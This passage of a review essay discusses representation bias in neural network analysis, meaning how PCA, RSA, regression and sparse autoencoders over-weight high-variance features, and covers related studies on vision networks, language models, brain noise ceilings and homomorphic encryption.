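They recommend starting from a complete description of the system's behaviour and checking whether the representations found so far account for all of it. This works well in the perceptrons, where anyone who kept only the top two components would notice that accuracy on parity had dropped to chance and could look for what was missing. But the check can miss failures that the test inputs don't cover. The four-dimensional bracket network of Friedman and colleagues would have passed on familiar structures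 and failed on new ones. The 2025 essay therefore calls for tests in widely varied settings, though it concedes that nobody may be able to describe a brain's behaviour fully.

### Changing the similarity measure

Another proposal is to compare systems with a measure that depends less on variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann repeated their RSA with cosine distance, which ignores the length of an activity pattern, and with rank correlations between the distance tables, and got qualitatively the same results. This is expected for cosine distance, because a strong feature still determines most of a pattern's direction.

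One could also rescale every direction to equal variance, which is called whitening. In the two-feature example, this would correct the problem and produce the correlations of 0.5. But most directions in the perceptrons' penultimate layer do not affect the answers, and whitening would make any weak noise in them as large as the signals. Lampinen and colleagues therefore warn that ignoring variance introduces "another large bias".

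Simulations support the warning. In *Is Representational Similarity Analysis Reliable?*, first posted in November 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often RSA and regression identify which of two sets of features produced a set of responses. They concluded that regression was better regardless of sample size, noise or number of features. The current version, revised and retitled *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, no longer supports such a general claim.

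When responses were a weighted sum of the features, regression was correct in 94.2% of runs and one form of RSA in 91.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When responses depended on an S-shaped function of the distances between inputs, the same form of RSA was correct more often than regression, in 99.0% of runs compared with 95.9%. Whitening the features lowered RSA's accuracy in every scheme, in one case almost to chance.

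Gao and colleagues did not give their active features unequal variances to imitate representation bias, so their study does not show which method is less affected by it. Regression onto activity is certainly vulnerable, since in the two-feature example a model that contains only e predicts 90% of the variance and would look excellent.

Fitting weights to improve the match between systems does not reliably help either. Gao and colleagues found that, in simulated brain recordings, fitted weights often improved the match for the correct model, but also for its rival, and made the choice between them no more accurate. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* reached a similar result with 20 vision models, fitted to 4.5 million human judgements of which of several objects was the odd one out. When the researchers generated artificial judgements from one model at a time, that model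 came out as the best fit less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements.

### Correcting for the bias

Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap in the perceptrons by training the hard feature first and counting every pattern of its input bits, but they do not offer this as a practical method. It requires control over training and a list of the features the system computes, and someone analyzing a language model or a brain usually has neither. A general correction factor is also unrealistic, because the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the architecture, the task and the other features present.

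A positive finding from PCA or RSA can stand despite the bias. The features that take up most of the variance in the networks studied do control outputs, and two networks that look alike because of an easy feature do share that part of their computation. Lampinen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that analysing representations is hopeless. The bias undermines the further inference that a feature which did not show up is absent or unimportant. In the 2025 essay, they worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the signals that are easiest to detect. They add that it would be worse if those signals were also the simplest to interpret, because the resulting explanations would seem more complete than they are.

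## Responses and later evidence: theory, larger networks and brains

Two networks can produce the same outputs from very different internal activity. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how different that activity can be in the simplest networks with a hidden layer. They cite Lampinen, Chan and Hermann only once, in a list of work on whether a network's behaviour determines its internal structure. Their paper is therefore relevant to the 2024 results but is not a reply to them.

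A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activity, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. But the hidden activity becomes QW₁x, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Braun and colleagues used this kind of freedom to build a network that solved its task perfectly while its hidden activity, drawn as a picture, formed an elephant.

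They then let networks drift through weight settings that all solved the task and compared the networks as they drifted. How well one network's activity predicted another's depended mainly on how constrained their weights were, and much less on whether they computed the same function. RSA scores between unconstrained networks rose and fell unpredictably even when the function was the same.

Real networks don't usually look this arbitrary, so some pressure must rule out most of these solutions. Good performance on new data does not do so. Nor does robustness to noise in the input, because the error that such noise adds depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. Noise in the weights is different. The hidden activity multiplies any noise in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any noise in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the added error grows with

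‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds all the inputs. Large hidden activity makes the first term large, and small activity needs large readout weights, which make the second term large. The solutions that minimise the sum all have the same distances between hidden patterns and differ only by rotations and reflections. RSA can compare such networks meaningfully.

The formula from Braun and colleagues also applies to features of unequal strength, though they do not discuss them. Suppose a linear network receives e and h and must output both. If its hidden activity is a·e·u + b·h·v, the readout weights must be 1/a and 1/b, and the penalty is a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b². This is about 11.1 for the earlier example, where a = 3 and b = 1, and reaches its minimum of 4 when a and b are both 1. Robustness to weight noise would therefore favour equal variance for features that matter equally.

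The theory explains why unequal shares need not harm the outputs, but not why trained networks favour easy features. It concerns linear networks, which cannot compute parity, so it could hardly explain that preference.

Nonlinear networks can also have different hidden representations and still produce the same outputs. In a network with 1,024 hidden rectifier units that classified handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues reshaped the hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also made changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing weights. Without noise, these changes did not increase the test error, but several made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights.

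### A network trained on photographs

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* is sometimes the only evidence offered that the biases extend beyond toy tasks. Lampinen and Hermann co-wrote it, so it is not a fully independent check. It is also not a response, since each of the two papers describes the other as concurrent work.

Fel and his co-authors trained one 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to 78.9% accuracy. They then extracted 10,000 "features" from its penultimate layer, about five for every unit. These features are directions learned by a method that rebuilds the layer's activity as a weighted sum of them.

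They scored a feature's complexity by how early in the network a linear probe can read it. The score is 1 minus the usable information the probe extracts, averaged over all layers, so features that become readable only at the end score high. Features for the colours of grass and sky, simple lines and watermarks scored low, while those for ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

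Simple features tended to appear earlier in training, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how late it appeared. Residual connections carried simple features forward almost unchanged after the first few blocks, while complex features built up gradually. By the end of training, simple features also contributed more to the class scores, though this was not yet true after the first pass through the data. The most important 1% of features became simpler during training, in the sense that earlier layers came to contain them.

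The finding about learning order fits the 2024 results well, but the finding about importance is harder to relate to them. Simple features mattered more in the ImageNet network, unlike in the 2024 experiments. If they also accounted for more variance, variance would be a fair rough guide to importance in that network.

The ImageNet study cannot settle this because it does not report how much variance each feature explains. Its features also come from a method that minimises squared error, so weak features may be missing from the 10,000. Lampinen and colleagues write in the 2025 essay that the study observed "similar biases" in a larger model, which goes a little beyond what it measured. The 2024 paper's description, "broadly compatible patterns", is more accurate.

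### Do sparse autoencoders miss weak features?

Lampinen and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that sparse autoencoders applied to language models would favour high-variance features, because the autoencoders are trained to minimise squared error, and might neglect other features that matter to the model's computations.

The closest thing to a test is in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which does not cite the 2024 paper. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activity patterns in 100 dimensions by adding up directions from a known set of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the right number of directions and the right sparsity, and checked how many of the true directions each one found.

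In the more realistic version, some directions were active in about 6% of patterns and others in only a few per million. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most frequent.

Every direction in this data had the same length and the same typical strength when active, so its share of the variance was nearly proportional to its frequency. The result fits the prediction. But variance cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the autoencoders also failed when all directions were equally frequent, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200. TopK gives the cleanest comparison, since it recovered 99.9% of the directions when frequencies were equal and less than half when they varied.

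Even that comparison is imperfect, because a rare direction has low variance but also gives the autoencoder few examples to learn from. The parity feature in the perceptrons was weak even though both of its values were common. A closer test would make some directions active as often as the others but at lower strength. It would also need a network whose outputs depend on those directions, since nothing in the artificial data makes one direction more important than another.

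Korznikov and colleagues also show that the usual scores would barely reveal such failures. They trained autoencoders on activity from the language model Gemma-2-2B, but forced the autoencoders' directions to stay close to random starting values. One explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for its normally trained counterpart. Another had features that were almost as easy to describe in words as those of a normally trained autoencoder.

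A high score can hide errors in real language models for another reason. In many of them, a few units take on enormous values at certain positions in the text. These "massive activations" help to direct the model's attention, and they can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what this does to autoencoders. If the first component has a share w of the variance, the total unexplained fraction is

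U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where U₁ is the unexplained fraction along that component and U₂ is the unexplained fraction of everything else. The autoencoders reproduced the first component almost perfectly, so U was close to (1 − w)·U₂. In Qwen-2.5-7B, everything outside the first component made up only about 0.1% of the variance. The autoencoder missed 33.0% of that remainder and still explained 99.96% of the total.

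Here one strong signal dominates the measure of success, but that signal comes from massive activations, so the result is not evidence of a bias towards simple features. It is also weaker evidence about what autoencoders learn than it appears from the headline numbers, because in most models the dominant first component distorted the score far more than it kept the autoencoder from learning the rest. When Delisle and Tan removed that component before training and added it back afterwards, the error on the remainder fell by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested.

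The first component badly distorted the rankings of feature importance. Different training runs rebuilt it from different sets of directions, and these dominated the rankings. In several models, over 40 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. Removing the component before training raised the share of the top 50 with a match to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

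The sparsity penalty may be a bigger reason than squared error that autoencoders miss complicated features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point to this penalty in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They model a behaviour such as reasoning as a stable cue along one direction, for instance the word "wait", plus variation spread over many directions. A common penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero.

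Suppose the penalty shrinks each coefficient by 0.2. A cue with a coefficient of 1 shrinks to 0.8. If variation of the same total size is spread evenly over 100 directions, each coefficient is typically around 0.1, and the penalty reduces about 95% of them to zero. The penalty therefore preserves much more of the cue than of the spread-out variation. This could matter for nonlinear features, which Lampinen and colleagues describe in the 2025 essay as spreading their variance over more dimensions.

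Ma and colleagues then examined autoencoder features that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. When they inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning, between 45% and 90% of these features became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. This fits their account, but the experiment does not show that the penalty is the cause.

### Early features and changing directions

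Another study of language models is relevant to learning order, though it does not cite the 2024 paper. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven points in the models' training. They followed about 50 features per model that stayed stable through most of training, most of which were present after the first 1%. They then removed all these features at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

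In the larger model, this removal raised the prediction error by 0.52 nats, a logarithmic unit (95% interval 0.48 to 0.56). Removing a similar number of less stable broad features raised it by 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17). In the smaller model, the increases were 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) and 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90), but these intervals overlap. Stecher and colleagues selected features for persistence and did not control the order of learning. Like the ImageNet study, their study suggests that early features often matter more in ordinary networks, so some of the attention a strong early feature gets may be justified.

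All these studies treat a direction as having one meaning. Lampinen and a different group of co-authors have since questioned that in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in and trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones. They included examples in which the model had to give the opposite of the true answer, so that the probe would not just track which answer the model was supposed to give.

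They then replayed conversations in which an AI system talks about its own consciousness or claims to be a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but its classifications reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, so that it classified false answers as factual. Steering along a fixed direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

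This problem is separate from representation bias, because strong and weak directions can both change meaning. It arises from adaptation to context, which the 2024 tasks hardly required. It also undermines probes, which the variance bias mostly does not affect.

### Motion perception

The one direct response comes from vision science. In a blog post of 30 September 2024, Bakhtiari (2024) saw a parallel between how people perceive motion and the paper's finding that new classifiers rely on the easy feature when both features predict the label well.

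When someone moves forward, the visual scene appears to expand. In monkeys, more neurons in a motion-sensitive brain area called MST prefer expansion than contraction. But when Bakhtiari and his colleagues showed noisy moving patterns to people, the viewers tended to report contraction, the opposite of the bias one might expect from the monkey neurons.

Bakhtiari attributes this to the conditions under which the visual system develops. Everyday motion is clear, so the visual system can rely on expansion neurons alone and treat their inactivity as contraction. In noise, those neurons respond weakly even to expansion, so the same rule mistakes expansion for contraction.

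To see whether artificial networks behave this way, he trained a classifier on a network's activity with both features highly predictive of the label, then tested it with both only weakly predictive. Its classifications shifted towards the category associated with the absence of the over-represented feature, as people's had. The parallel is suggestive, but over-representation in MST means that more neurons encode a feature, whereas the 2024 paper mainly measures variance. The two motions are also opposites, while the paper's features are independent.

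Bakhtiari also proposes that a good model of the brain should share its asymmetries. Building one would mean matching the tasks an animal learns, the order it learns them in and the statistics of its surroundings. Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, mostly treat the asymmetries as something to separate from the computation. The right approach depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone asking whether two systems can solve the same task should discount the asymmetries, but someone predicting the systems' errors on noisy inputs needs to include them.

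### Noise ceilings and shared brain signals

These experiments cannot show whether brains favour simple features as the perceptrons do. Lampinen and colleagues point out that brains probably learn by different rules and have to save energy. The 2025 essay discusses what would follow if brains did have such biases.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not predict them completely. Researchers often estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by checking how well one person's recordings predict another's. A model that does equally well has reached this ceiling, but what it fails to predict may not be only noise.

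Lampinen and colleagues object that two people could compute the same hard feature with patterns of activity that do not map onto each other. Researchers comparing their activity would then count part of a shared computation as noise. In the RSA comparisons of perceptrons, for example, a network trained only on easy features would exceed a ceiling based on networks trained on hard ones, even though it could not do any of those networks' tasks.

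The essay also cites a 2025 study of language comprehension by Tuckute and colleagues, which found a few dimensions of brain activity that different people shared. Most of the variance that was reliable within each person lay outside those dimensions. This shows that brain activity differs greatly between people, but some of the difference may have nothing to do with understanding language.

A ceiling based on repeated recordings from the same person would avoid the problem but create another. A model could compute everything that person's brain does and still score poorly by encoding it differently.

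### Computing on encrypted data

For the worst case, Lampinen and colleagues turn to homomorphic encryption, a kind of encryption that allows a computer to calculate with data it cannot read. One scheme works with ordinary integers. Choose a secret odd number p, and encrypt a bit m as

c = m + 2r + pq

where r is a small random number and q is a large one. To decrypt c, divide by p, keep the remainder, and check whether it is odd.

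With p = 101, one encryption of the bit 1 is 714 (r = 3, q = 7) and another is 510 (r = 2, q = 5). Their sum, 1,224, leaves a remainder of 12, which is even and decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits. Their product, 364,140, leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd and decrypts to 1, their AND. Whoever added and multiplied the numbers never needed to know p. (Real schemes use vastly larger numbers and also have to keep the random part from growing too large.)

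Any computation on bits can be built from XOR and AND, so a system could in principle carry out all its intermediate steps in this form. A linear probe would recover nothing useful from those steps, and the distances between patterns would mostly reflect the random numbers. A system can therefore compute reliably without any simple relation between its activity and the features it uses.

The encryption example shows only what is possible. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that brains or trained networks encrypt their activity, and they note that computing on encrypted data is generally too slow for many practical uses. The need to compute efficiently may be one reason why real systems use more readable codes and often resemble one another. The essay also considers a less encouraging explanation, that these systems resemble one another mainly in their easiest features.

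### Is "bias" the right word?

The essay takes seriously the objection that these representations are not biased at all. A network must compute a hard feature differently from an easy one, so a difference in the activity may simply reflect a real difference in the computation. The difference also has real effects. For example, a strong feature takes a larger push to change. Bakhtiari's simulation strengthens the objection, because there the asymmetry changes which errors a classifier makes.

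Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this view. They reply that the differences still lead to biased conclusions. This is a good defence of the paper's practical warning, but it attributes the bias to the person analysing the network rather than to the network itself. Whether a conclusion is biased then depends on the question. For example, variance is a poor measure of how much a feature contributes to the outputs, but a reasonable measure of how large a disturbance the feature can withstand.
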